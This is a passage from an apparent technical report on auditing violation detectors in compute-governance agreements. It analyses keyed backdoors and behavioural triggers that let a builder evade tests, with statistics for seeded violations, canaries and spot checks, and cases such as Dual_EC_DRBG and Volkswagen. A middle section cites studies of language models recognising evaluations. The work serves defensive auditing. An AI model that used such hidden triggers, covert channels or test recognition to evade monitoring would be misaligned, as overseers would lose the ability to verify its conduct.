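The company may not control every field. Customers may name their own jobs, and the auditor's instruments may measure the power consumption. Such fields should not be in the count, but the company needs only enough of the others. The company also cannot sign a value it cannot predict, so a signature has to leave out any reading the instruments add later. If the auditor catches an exempted record, they can then change those readings and the detector will still not flag the record. This gives the auditor many misses to show instead of one.

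Replacing the company's records with independent observations further reduces the company's control but doesn't eliminate it. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) held that America's "national technical means" of surveillance were ample to detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating. But the inspected side still decides where to park the trucks that appear in a satellite photograph. If it had also supplied the program that analysed the photographs, it could have arranged the trucks to trigger a backdoor in that program.

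Noise is a more serious obstacle for the company. Anderson describes American postal censors in the Second World War who moved the hands of watches in parcels, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. Rewording preserves the meaning but destroys any code in the choice of words. The auditor could similarly round numbers or rename jobs before the detector reads the records.

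Such treatment has to be thorough. A plain signature fails if one bit changes, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the builder can make the trigger withstand small changes by using error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that the receiver can repair damage. According to a standard result in information theory, randomly flipping 11% of the bits only halves the information that can get through. A 128-bit code would need at least about 256 bits of free choice, and the free format in the table has 1,868 when the detector reads 35 jobs together. Anderson concludes that a warden can block the channel completely if the hidden information separates cleanly from the legitimate content and the warden understands that content at least as well as the prisoners do. Otherwise, the warden may only be able to narrow the channel.

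Limiting the bandwidth of covert signals helps less against an exemption triggered by a secret key than against other kinds of cheating. Cankaya thinks keeping covert physical signals from a data centre below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them, and such a limit could make large-scale secret AI work impractical. But at one kilobit per second, a 128-bit trigger would still take only about an eighth of a second to send.

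The detector could instead read only coarse summaries, such as a single monthly figure for the percentage of computing time spent on training models, rounded to a whole number. There would then be 101 possible inputs, and the auditor could test them all in a few minutes. But such a summary leaves out most of what the detector is supposed to check. Cankaya expects totals to reveal little about whether a company deployed only approved models or used them for forbidden purposes, and therefore wants evidence that identifies each computation. Records that detailed make violations easier to recognise, but also give the company more room for a trigger.

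Some detail can be removed without this loss because the rules don't depend on it. An agreement that limits what a cluster computes, for example, rarely depends on a job's name or the last millisecond of its run time. Fields are harder to handle when they matter to the rules and the company can vary them freely, such as the wording of a prompt when the rules forbid certain uses of a model. The same request can be worded in many ways, and the detector has to read the wording to judge the request.

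### Coded and behavioural triggers

A trigger can be a pattern of conduct rather than a code, such as a job that starts within a minute of two cancelled jobs from the same account. A neural network can learn to respond to such a pattern during training, so someone who reads the detector's code may find no signature check. The company's staff can also produce the pattern without special software.

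This trigger is simple, so an auditor who finds one exempted record and recognises the pattern can arrange two cancelled jobs before another violation and confirm that the detector misses it too.

A behavioural trigger can also occur by accident. Suppose the auditor seeds 3,000 violations by inserting breaches into randomly chosen live records, leaving their surroundings unchanged, including any cancelled jobs. A pattern that occurs in 1 in 1,000 ordinary records then has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one test, and one that occurs in 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance. A 128-bit code would have practically no chance of appearing.

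An auditor can hit the pattern without discovering it. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the few extra misses are hard to notice among the ordinary ones, as they were with ten parity conditions. The auditor has to examine the missed records individually and look for what they have in common, and someone who looks only at the jobs themselves will not think of the cancelled jobs that preceded them.

The company can make an accident less likely by adding conditions. If 40 independent features each occur in half of all records, a record with all 40 is as rare as one that meets 40 parity conditions. But the staff would then have to follow a long recipe exactly, and the auditor could still reproduce it from one captured record. A builder who expects only black-box tests therefore has good reason to prefer a signature. If the builder expects the auditor to read the code, a behavioural trigger may be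 safer, since it can pass for an ordinary blind spot.

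## Testing with seeded violations and held-out examples

An auditor who can only submit records will probably begin with seeded violations, because the right answer to each is known in advance and any that the detector fails to flag is a miss. The miss rate is easy to calculate from these tests, but the calculation depends on how the auditor chose the records.

### From a list of rules to a number of tests

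The auditor first lists the kinds of violation and defines each precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a record belongs to it. In the worked case, these might include running an unapproved model, splitting one forbidden job into several small ones, and falsifying a run time. The auditor then needs a pool of test records for each kind, which can come from confirmed past breaches or from a program that generates varied records.

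Next, the auditor fixes the number of tests, n, and draws n records at random. If the detector misses a share p of the pool, the sampling formula from the worked case gives a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ that the tests include at least one miss. If the auditor sees no miss, the same formula gives an upper bound on p. At 95% confidence, that bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Cankaya tabulates the formula for an inspector who samples possibly flawed items. The same figures apply if each item is a seeded violation and the flaw is a miss:

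| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a miss if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of seeing a miss if the true rate is 1% | Upper bound on the miss rate if no test shows a miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | practically certain | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | practically certain | 0.03% |

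The total number of requests hardly affects what violation rate a spot check can rule out. In one of Cankaya's examples, a computing fleet answers 17 billion requests a day and inspectors check about 11,000 of them, or one in 1.6 million. If they find no violations that day, they can rule out a non-compliant share above 0.028% with 95% confidence.

Real detectors miss some violations, so the auditor also needs an upper bound on the miss rate for tests that turn up misses. One miss in 300 tests gives a bound of about 1.6%, and three misses give about 2.6%. With 60 misses in 3,000 tests, the measured rate is 2% and the bound is about 2.5%. If the builder then repairs the detector, the auditor has to draw new records, because a builder who has seen the old ones could fix only those cases.

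An auditor with 3,000 tests and ten kinds of violation can run 300 tests of each. If the detector misses 1% of every kind, each kind has about a 5% chance of producing no misses in its 300 tests, and the chance that at least one of the ten produces none is about 40%. To be 95% confident in the results for all ten kinds together, the auditor has to accept an upper bound on the miss rate of about 1.75% for each kind instead of 1%.

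### Which violations the bound covers

The formula assumes that no check overlooks a flaw. Seeded violations meet this assumption when the flaw is a failure to flag the test record, since the auditor knows that the record contains a violation. But a test without the key will overlook a keyed exemption in the detector, because the exemption stays inactive. The formula therefore puts no limit on the chance that such an exemption exists.

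The bound also applies only to the pool from which the auditor drew the tests. Records that the auditor wrote by hand are not a random sample, so a clean result on them shows only that the detector reports those records. Near-copies also weaken the bound. Suppose the auditor makes 300 tests by filling in ten templates with different names and dates, and the detector's answer depends only on the template. The auditor has effectively run ten tests, so a clean result bounds the miss rate at 26% rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

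Even a properly measured miss rate applies to a violator who picks violations without knowing how the detector will respond. The company has its own copy of the detector, so even without a backdoor it can test different versions of a planned violation and go ahead only with one that the detector misses. If each version had an independent 1% chance of being missed, the company would have to try about 100 on average. A lower miss rate would make the search longer, but the company can automate it.

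With a keyed exemption, the company can skip the search. Suppose the exemption uses a 128-bit trigger and the auditor's pool is every possible record of some forbidden job, with the arbitrary fields filled in at random. About one record in 2¹²⁸ would carry a working trigger. The auditor could correctly state that the detector misses at most 0.1% of this pool, even though the detector misses every one of the company's own violations.

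### How much a pass should change the auditor's mind

A test result supports one explanation over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds.

Suppose an auditor runs 300 seeded violations and the detector reports them all. A detector that catches every ordinary violation is certain to pass, while one that misses 1% passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The pass is therefore strong evidence for the first detector over the second, with a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1. If the better detector misses 0.1% of violations instead of none, it passes 74% of the time, and the ratio is still about 15 to 1.

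Now compare the perfect detector with the same detector plus a keyed exemption. Both pass, apart from the negligible chance that a test happens to carry a valid trigger. The ratio is 1 to 1, and more tests do not move it:

| Seeded violations, all reported | No ordinary misses against a 1% miss rate | No ordinary misses against the same detector with a keyed exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
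| 300 | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 12 trillion to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Passing the test can even raise the probability that a detector has a keyed exemption. Suppose an auditor initially assigns a 60% probability to a sound detector, 30% to one with a 1% miss rate, and 10% to one with a keyed exemption. After the detector passes 300 tests, these probabilities become about 84%, 2% and 14%. The tests have nearly ruled out the ordinary fault, which makes both remaining explanations more probable, but the odds between them are still 6 to 1.

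Faster testing would not help either. An auditor who ran a trillion tests a second for a century would run about 3 × 10²¹ tests, and the chance that at least one hit a 128-bit trigger would be about 10⁻¹⁷. If the trigger is a signature, the theorem explained earlier extends this result to auditors who choose their tests cleverly.

### Held-out examples

Unlike seeded violations, a held-out set includes compliant records, so it also measures false alarms. If a detector is right on 98% of 3,000 held-out records, the margin of error on that accuracy is about half a percentage point.

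Overall accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. If one record in 1,000 contains a violation, a random set of 3,000 records contains about three, and a program that never reports anything scores 99.9%. The auditor should therefore calculate the miss rate on the violations alone and add enough violations to estimate it reliably. The held-out test then has the same statistics as a test with seeded violations.

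Testing on held-out examples has the same weakness as seeding violations. A backdoored detector scores as well as the clean one because backdoored inputs have what Goldwasser and colleagues call "vanishing density" in the data. The builder doesn't need to arrange this separately, because valid signatures practically never occur by accident, so a held-out set that the key holder had no part in contains none.

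The company may well have influenced the held-out set, since it writes the records. If it was already using the exemption when the auditor collected them, the set may contain exempted violations, and their effect on the detector's score depends on who labelled them. If an independent examiner recognises a violation and labels it as one, the detector's failure to flag it counts as a miss. If the labels came from the company or from the detector itself, the record is marked compliant, so the failure to flag it counts as a correct answer and slightly improves the score.

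Sometimes the auditor sees only summary figures, not the records. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker standard, statistic-access undetectability, in which the observer may request only averages, such as the program's error rate over the whole distribution. A backdoor meets the standard at tolerance ε if no permitted average differs by more than ε between the clean and backdoored programs. A builder can achieve this without cryptography. If the company reports accuracy to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, exempting one record in 10,000 shifts the true accuracy by at most a hundredth of a point, which usually won't change the reported figure. An auditor who can choose between receiving a score report and submitting records should therefore choose to submit records.

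### Altering the builder's own records

Test records that the auditor invents lack whatever the company puts into its real ones. The auditor can do better by taking a real record, inserting a violation and submitting the result. If the company marks its violations with a simple trigger, such as a fixed word in the job description, some of the altered records will still contain it.

Suppose 500 of the company's million records are exempted violations that carry such a word. An auditor who inserts violations into 2,900 randomly chosen records has about a 77% chance of picking at least one of them. The detector will miss the violation inserted there, but at an ordinary miss rate of 2% it will also miss about 58 others. The auditor can use the remaining 100 tests to tell these misses apart by copying each missed violation into a plain record built from scratch. If the detector misses the copy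 too, the violation itself is probably the cause. If it reports the copy, something in the company's record caused the miss, and the auditor can examine that record to find it.

After a violation is inserted, the parity conditions described earlier hold only by chance. The insertion changes some of the record's bits, and every group it touches may end up with the wrong parity. If it randomly alters the bits in three groups, the trigger still works in about one case in eight. A signature that covers the rest of the record fails if any of the covered part changes. When the trigger fails, the detector reports the inserted violation just as a detector without the backdoor would. The auditor records a success and learns nothing about the exemption, even if the record carried a valid signature before the insertion.

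The auditor can also test without inserting a violation. The auditor takes a real record that the detector did not flag, changes a detail irrelevant to the rules, such as the last digit of a seed, and submits it again. If the record was an exempted violation, even this small change breaks its signature, and the detector reports the violation that the company had hidden. If 500 in a million records are exempted, 3,000 such tests have about a 78% chance of including at least one. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers testers who have no help from the key holder, whereas here the company has supplied the signed record.

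The harmless change is a good test against a careless builder, but it works only if the auditor has real records, is free to alter them, and changes a detail that the signature covers. If the builder has protected the trigger with error-correcting codes, changing a single digit is not enough to disable it. If the company breaks the rules only ten times a year, 3,000 tests have about a 3% chance of including one of those violations. A change of verdict is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, but it leads the auditor to a record that an examiner can read, and a real breach in that record matters regardless of why it was not flagged.

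Goldwasser and colleagues designed some backdoors to survive an inspection of the weights. One of these, which they call "highly replicable", is for a method called random Fourier features, and the builder activates it by adding the same secret pattern to any input. If even one record leaked both with and without the pattern, an auditor could subtract one version from the other and add the difference to seeded violations.

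### The random number generator that passed its tests

Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator mentioned earlier, is a well-documented case in cryptography of a product that could pass every official test even though its designer might have held a secret key to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised it in June 2006. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers for its keys, and a generator like this produces as many as the software requires from a small amount of true randomness.

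*The NIST SP 800-90 Deterministic Random Bit Generator Validation System (DRBGVS)* (Hall, 2009) describes the procedure vendors had to pass to get official validation. A laboratory sends the vendor a file of randomly generated inputs, the vendor's software returns its outputs, and the laboratory compares them with the expected ones. Each test case has 15 trials. Seeded violations work on the same principle, because the tester knows the right answer beforehand. Hall writes that the validation tests sample a small number of the possible cases, help to find accidental errors and "are not designed to detect intentional attempts to misrepresent conformance".

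Dual_EC_DRBG could pass because the problem was in the standard, which the software was supposed to follow. The standard specifies two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding P to itself s times gives a point sP. This is easy to compute even for an enormous s, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and works as follows:

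1. From the current state s, it computes the point sQ, takes the first coordinate, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It computes sP and takes the first coordinate as the next state.

Someone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can take an output and try all 65,536 possibilities for its missing 16 bits, which leaves a manageable number of candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker can then predict what the generator will produce, including the secret keys. From its first version, the standard let users mix in extra input, which can block the attack or force the attacker to guess that input as well.

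A number d with this property exists for the standard's two points, but it was not known whether anyone had it. The designer could have picked a secret number first and calculated Q from it. The generator's outputs would be the same either way, so it is equally likely to pass a comparison with expected answers whether or not the designer kept d. A pass therefore gives a laboratory no evidence about whether the designer did.

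People found the weakness by studying the equations. Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented it in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not know the secret behind the official Q, so they made a replacement Q from a random number of their own and attacked that version. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, since they did not know how Q was chosen. Schneier went further in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, writing that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor".

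Insiders had asked about Q much earlier, according to the history in *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected the idea of generating Q another way and had told him not to discuss that idea publicly. Two people at Certicom had discovered the attack by January 2005, and Ferguson reported it that year to the American standards body ANSI.

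NIST responded by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but it advised against doing so. The validation rules also accepted only the prescribed points, so a vendor who replaced Q to remove the possible backdoor could not get that version validated. An auditor can make the same mistake by requiring a detector to match a reference version that the builder supplied, because the comparison would then confirm that the exemption was intact.

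After the 2007 presentation, NIST kept the generator in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified NSA memos that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. Bernstein and colleagues point out that dozens of commercial software libraries offered the generator by then. Someone with a similar key to a violation detector could also have years to use it after experts first suspected a backdoor and before any documents confirmed it.

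In 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands studied the generator's output and showed that its numbers were measurably biased, a serious defect in a random number generator. The obvious repair, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the backdoor, but NIST published the standard with the bias intact. The validation system missed even an accidental bug in the widely used OpenSSL library, approving a version whose self-test failed every time someone configured it to use Dual_EC_DRBG.

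The parallel with a violation detector is imperfect because Dual_EC_DRBG needs no trigger in its input. The key holder only has to read its output. Its design was also public, so outsiders could analyse it, while an auditor with black-box access to a detector cannot inspect its design. An auditor who can read and change the detector's code could copy Shumow and Ferguson's method. If a signature check affects the verdict, the auditor can replace the verification key with their own, sign a seeded violation and see whether the detector fails to flag it. This would demonstrate the mechanism without the builder's key.

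### What these tests are good for

Seeded violations and held-out examples find ordinary faults well, and finding a large fault takes very few tests. If a detector misses 60% of forbidden requests in some language, five tests in that language have a 99% chance of showing at least one miss. An auditor with 3,000 tests could run five on each of 600 kinds of violation before deciding which kinds to test 300 times. This first pass is more likely to find a blind spot than 3,000 tests of the violations everyone already has in mind.

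After every update, the auditor can also run the same records through the old and new versions to see which verdicts have changed, and use fresh records to check whether the builder has merely fitted the detector to the old ones. The auditor can publish a miss rate for each kind of violation, so that people who rely on the detector know where it is weak.

These tests also make crude cheating risky. A builder who simply leaves out a rule, or exempts every job from one department, is likely to fail a competent test. To cheat and still pass, the builder needs something like a keyed exemption, which requires room in the records for a trigger and a secret that someone could leak.

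These benefits depend on the builder not recognising the tests. If the company runs the detector on its own machines, its staff could notice 3,000 violations arriving in one afternoon and route them to a version without the backdoor. The auditor can avoid this by running a sealed copy, or by submitting the tests a few at a time among the company's ordinary records.

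## Canaries and spot checks during live operation

Canaries, which are test violations hidden among the company's live records, expose a detector that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A detector with a keyed exemption doesn't need to recognise tests, because it reports a canary like any other violation that lacks a valid trigger. Hiding the test therefore doesn't expose the exemption. The two faults are easy to confuse, since in both cases the detector passes its audit and then misses the builder's own violations.

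### The cars that recognised a test

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, says it set out in 2013 to learn whether diesel cars could be clean in ordinary driving. It hired a team from West Virginia University. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on hilly rural roads. Yet the two worst cars, both Volkswagens, passed the official test cycle on rollers in the state regulator's laboratory, emitting about half the permitted amount or less. Cold starts could not explain the gap, because the engines were warm during the road trials, which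 normally keeps emissions down.

Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars, but their results led regulators to investigate. In September 2015, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen's software detected official testing and turned the emission controls fully on only then (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted the cheat that month, after both agencies demanded an explanation. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cheat affected about 590,000 vehicles, with model years going back to 2009.

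The software did not recognise a drive through Los Angeles as a test, so it did not turn the controls fully on. The team also measured the exhaust itself. It had scanned all three cars for fault codes beforehand and found none, so if it had relied on those codes, it would have missed the problem even though the software did not detect the test. The variety of routes mattered too, because the second car stayed within the limit on level stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A short drive on a flat motorway might have cleared it.

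### Models that recognise evaluations

A detector built on a language model might recognise tests without being programmed to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were evaluations. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial model families the newest model scored highest.

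These scores measure an ability the researchers asked the models to use. They do not show that a model looks for tests unprompted or acts differently when it finds one. However, according to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Tests that start from real material are harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. The models' awareness of being evaluated was close to its level in real use and far lower than in conventional evaluations. An auditor can similarly insert a breach into a copy of a live record.

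A canary with realistic content can still be a poor test if it is handled differently from real records. Williams and colleagues predicted that one kind of misconduct, which they call calculator hacking, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. A canary should therefore pass through the same equipment as the company's other records.

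Sometimes the task alone gives a model reason to suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. Similarly, a canary stands out if it contains a serious breach of a kind that never appears in the company's records.

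### Placing canaries and comparing the results

The company also knows which jobs it ran, so staff can identify a canary by looking for a record that matches none of them. To prevent this, the auditor could hire computing time under an ordinary customer's name and run a job that breaks the rules harmlessly, so that the company's own systems produce the record. The parties would have to agree beforehand that such jobs do not count as breaches. The auditor could also deposit a hash of the list of canaries in advance, so that nobody can later pass off a real violation as a test. These canaries cover only what a customer can do, so they may reveal little about how the detector treats jobs from the company's own departments.

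The auditor can then submit the same kinds of violation both openly and as canaries and compare the miss rates, much as investigators compared the Volkswagens on the rollers and on the road. Suppose a detector reports violations only when it recognises a test, it recognises 90% of canaries, and its ordinary miss rate is 2%. It will miss about 6 of 300 open tests but about 35 of 300 canaries, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. A detector with a keyed exemption will miss about 6 in each set.

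| | Detector that reports only when it recognises a test | Detector with a keyed exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Default response to a violation | Silence | Report |
| Seeded violation submitted openly | Report | Report |
| Well-hidden canary | Silence | Report |
| Builder's own violation | Silence | Silence, if the record carries a valid trigger |

The theorem about signature-based backdoors also applies to canaries, because its proof requires only that testers lack the key, not that they announce their tests.

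### Re-running the detector or reading the record

Canaries lack the key because the auditor creates them. A spot check draws on the company's own records, which may include violations the backdoor exempted, and its value depends on who examines those records.

If the auditor re-runs the builder's detector, the trigger is still in the record, so the detector again raises no alert. The auditor could re-run it on all one million records and find none of the exempted violations. Using several computers from different suppliers does not help if they all run the same detector. Re-running can still reveal that someone at the company deleted an alert or used a different version of the detector from the one the company declared.

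An independent examiner reads the record and decides whether it shows a violation, without using the builder's detector. The trigger therefore has no effect on the examiner, who sees a forbidden job with a random-looking seed. If the sample includes a violation that the trigger exempted, the examiner can recognise it as easily as the same violation without the trigger.

The claim that spot checks miss a keyed exemption therefore holds only for checks that re-run the detector. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that randomized spot-checks fail, but they had in mind a bank that draws from validation data, where backdoored inputs practically never occur. A live spot check samples from live records, which include exempted ones once a company uses its exemption.

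Independent examination works only if the examiner has not learned from the detector's verdicts. A program trained on those verdicts would have seen exempted violations labelled as compliant. The company must also commit to its records before it can know which ones the auditor will select.

The inspected party must also be unable to hide incriminating records by claiming to have lost them. In Cankaya's design, it fails the check if it cannot produce a requested record that matches the earlier hash. If the agreement instead tolerated one lost record in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three lost records anyway, and a fourth that was deliberately withheld would probably not raise suspicion.

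### How many records an examiner must read

Suppose k of the company's N records are exempted violations, and the examiner reads n records drawn at random and recognises every violation among them. Each exempted violation is left out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ. With ten exempted violations among one million records, a sample of 3,000 gives a chance of 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%. For a 95% chance, the examiner would have to read about 259,000 records.

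| Exempted violations among one million records | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |

The last row matches the earlier result that 3,000 clean checks limit the share of flawed records to 0.1%. That limit is useful if a violation matters only when the company repeats it a thousand times. If ten forbidden jobs are enough to do serious harm, the auditor needs to detect a share of 0.001%. In Cankaya's example of a fleet with 17 billion daily requests, a day of clean checks cannot rule out that nearly 4.8 million requests are flawed.

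An auditor can improve the odds by sampling where violations are most likely. Suppose that any job big enough to matter must be among the 50,000 that used the most electricity, according to meters the company does not control. If the auditor draws all 3,000 sampled records from that group, the chance of finding at least one of the ten rises to 46%, and about 13,000 records give a 95% chance. This leaves the other 950,000 records unchecked, so it would be prudent to keep part of the sample for them.

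Smaller units of evidence also help, and Cankaya notes that they are not necessarily less informative. If each job's record consists of 100 slices and any slice of a forbidden job reveals the violation, the examiner can read 300,000 random slices instead of 3,000 whole records. For the same amount of reading, this raises the chance of finding at least one of the ten forbidden jobs from 3% to 95%. This works for a job that does the same forbidden thing from start to finish, but fails if the evidence is in a single line.

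Real examiners miss some violations. One who recognises only half of them must read about 518,000 records for a 95% chance of catching at least one. A crude program that recognises only 26% of violations but reads all one million records does as well as a perfect examiner who reads 259,000, provided its misses are independent.

### The cost in confidentiality

The company accepted a violation detector so that the auditor would see only breaches. But an independent examiner who reads 259,000 records sees more than a quarter of the company's records for the year, nearly all of them lawful.

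Random sampling is equally likely to select any record, lawful or not. The auditor's chance of finding at least one of the ten exempted violations is 3% with a sample of 3,000 and 95% with a sample of 259,000. A customer who ran ten lawful jobs has the same chance of having at least one of them read. For a customer with 1,000 jobs, that chance is 95% even with the smaller sample. Drawing more records at random therefore increases the ten-job customer's exposure as much as it increases the chance of detection.

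In Cankaya's design, software on sealed computers would examine the records, so no person would have to read the lawful ones and the company might agree to a much larger sample. But the auditor would then need a program that can recognise violations and that the builder did not make. An auditor who already had a good one would have had less reason to accept the builder's detector.

### Whether one detection is enough

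A common reply to low detection rates is that a cheat who fears exposure has to escape detection every time, because the auditor needs to catch them only once. Cankaya takes this argument from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which covers how parties who distrust each other can compute a joint result without revealing their private data.

Cryptographers had usually assumed either that dishonest parties follow the rules but snoop, or that they will do anything. Protecting against the second type takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell propose an intermediate type, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Their protocols guarantee that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a program, and the parties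 open one at random to check that it is correct, which gives ε = 1/2. If they prepare ten copies and open nine, ε rises to 9/10.

The guarantee depends on the check revealing a bad copy whenever the parties open one. Aumann and Lindell considered a looser definition, under which no efficient test could tell a covert adversary's messages from honest ones. They rejected it partly because such a test could exist without the honest parties having it. An auditor with black-box access lacks the test in the same way. The exempted records carry valid signatures and the lawful ones do not, but the auditor does not have the verification key needed to tell them apart.

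For the ten exempted violations, the probability of detection depends on the method, and so does the loss from exposure that it would take to deter the company:

| Check | Chance of finding at least one of the ten | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the builder's detector on any number of records | practically zero | no realistic loss is enough |
| Independent examination of 3,000 records | 3% | 34 |
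| Independent examination of 30,000 records | 26% | 3.8 |
| Independent examination of 259,000 records | 95% | 1.05 |

One detection is enough only if the check can detect the violation. If it can, deterrence at first grows roughly in proportion to the sampling rate. A 3% chance of being caught may deter a company that would lose its licence over a small gain, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage may accept that risk. Aumann and Lindell explicitly allow for adversaries who weigh the risk against the benefit.

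A company can also do better by cheating on a large scale than on a small one if the penalty is fixed and early discovery does not cut the cheating short. Suppose each violation is worth one unit to the company and the penalty for exposure is 500 units, however many violations there were. With a sample of 3,000, ten violations bring a gain of ten units and an expected loss of about 15. A thousand violations bring a gain of 1,000 units and an expected loss of about 475.

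The auditor gains an advantage over time if the company has to keep its records. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, so that a cheat has to guess what future programs will detect. This strengthens deterrence as long as someone other than the builder writes the newer software. If it is an update of the builder's detector, the builder can keep the exemption in it.

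### When a detection can be explained away

Aumann and Lindell also require that the honest parties accuse someone only if that party really cheated. An examiner who has to judge what a job was for cannot guarantee this. If the examiner wrongly flags 1% of lawful records, a sample of 3,000 produces about 30 false alarms but contains, on average, only 0.03 exempted violations. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. Even if the examiner wrongly flagged one lawful record in 10,000, about ten alarms in eleven would be false.

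According to Cankaya, an inspected party has less to fear from detection if it knows it can blame anomalies on malfunctions, but the agreement soon collapses if the inspecting party treats every malfunction as a deliberate breach. The company could also deliberately run lawful jobs that look suspicious until the auditor gets used to dismissing alarms.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand for typical false alarms and agreeing on a procedure that reveals information in steps until the parties can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. In the worked case, a second examiner might read the flagged record, and the company might then have to explain the job and produce the related files. Each step discloses more, usually about lawful work, so the more false alarms there are, the more confidential information is revealed. Cankaya leaves open how the procedure should work and asks readers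 for suggestions from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear agreements.

Even when everyone accepts that a record shows a violation, the company can say that the detector missed it by accident. If the ordinary miss rate is 2%, a detector without an exemption would miss a given violation one time in 50. A detector with an exemption would always miss it if the record carried a valid trigger, so a single unreported violation favours the exemption over an accident by 50 to 1, and two independent ones by 2,500 to 1. But a sample of 3,000 has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of including two of the ten. The company may also have deliberately found and used an ordinary blind spot, which would leave violations unreported without a backdoor.

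The breach may justify a penalty regardless of why the detector failed to flag it. To decide whether to keep using the detector, the auditor can apply the harmless-change test (described earlier) to the captured record.

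## What silence from a violations-only detector shows

For most of the year, the auditor in the worked case has no captured record to examine. The detector has checked thousands of jobs and reported nothing. How strongly that silence suggests there were no violations depends on how likely the detector was to report one if it occurred. A keyed exemption lowers that likelihood without lowering any test score.

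### The arithmetic

Consider a single job that the auditor has some reason to suspect. Four numbers matter:

- v is the probability that the job broke the rules, as the auditor judged it before seeing the detector's output.
- s is the share of violations without a key that the detector reports.
- q is the chance that a violation carries a working key.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of lawful jobs that the detector reports.

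If the job broke the rules, the detector reports it only when the record has no key (probability 1 − q) and the detector recognises the violation (probability s). The chance of silence is therefore 1 − s(1 − q). If the job was lawful, the chance of silence is 1 − f. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(violation given silence) = v(1 − s(1 − q)) / [v(1 − s(1 − q)) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

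Suppose there are 2,000 such jobs, v is 10%, s is 95%, f is zero and half of all violations carry a key. Then 200 jobs broke the rules. The detector misses all 100 that carry a key and five of the other 100. It is also silent on the 1,800 lawful jobs. Of the 1,905 silent results, 105, or 5.5%, are missed violations. If no violation carried a key, the detector would miss only ten of the 200, and the figure would be about 0.6%. If every violation carried one, the figure would be 10%, the same as the violation rate before the detector ran.

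| Share of unkeyed violations reported (s) | q = 0 | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |

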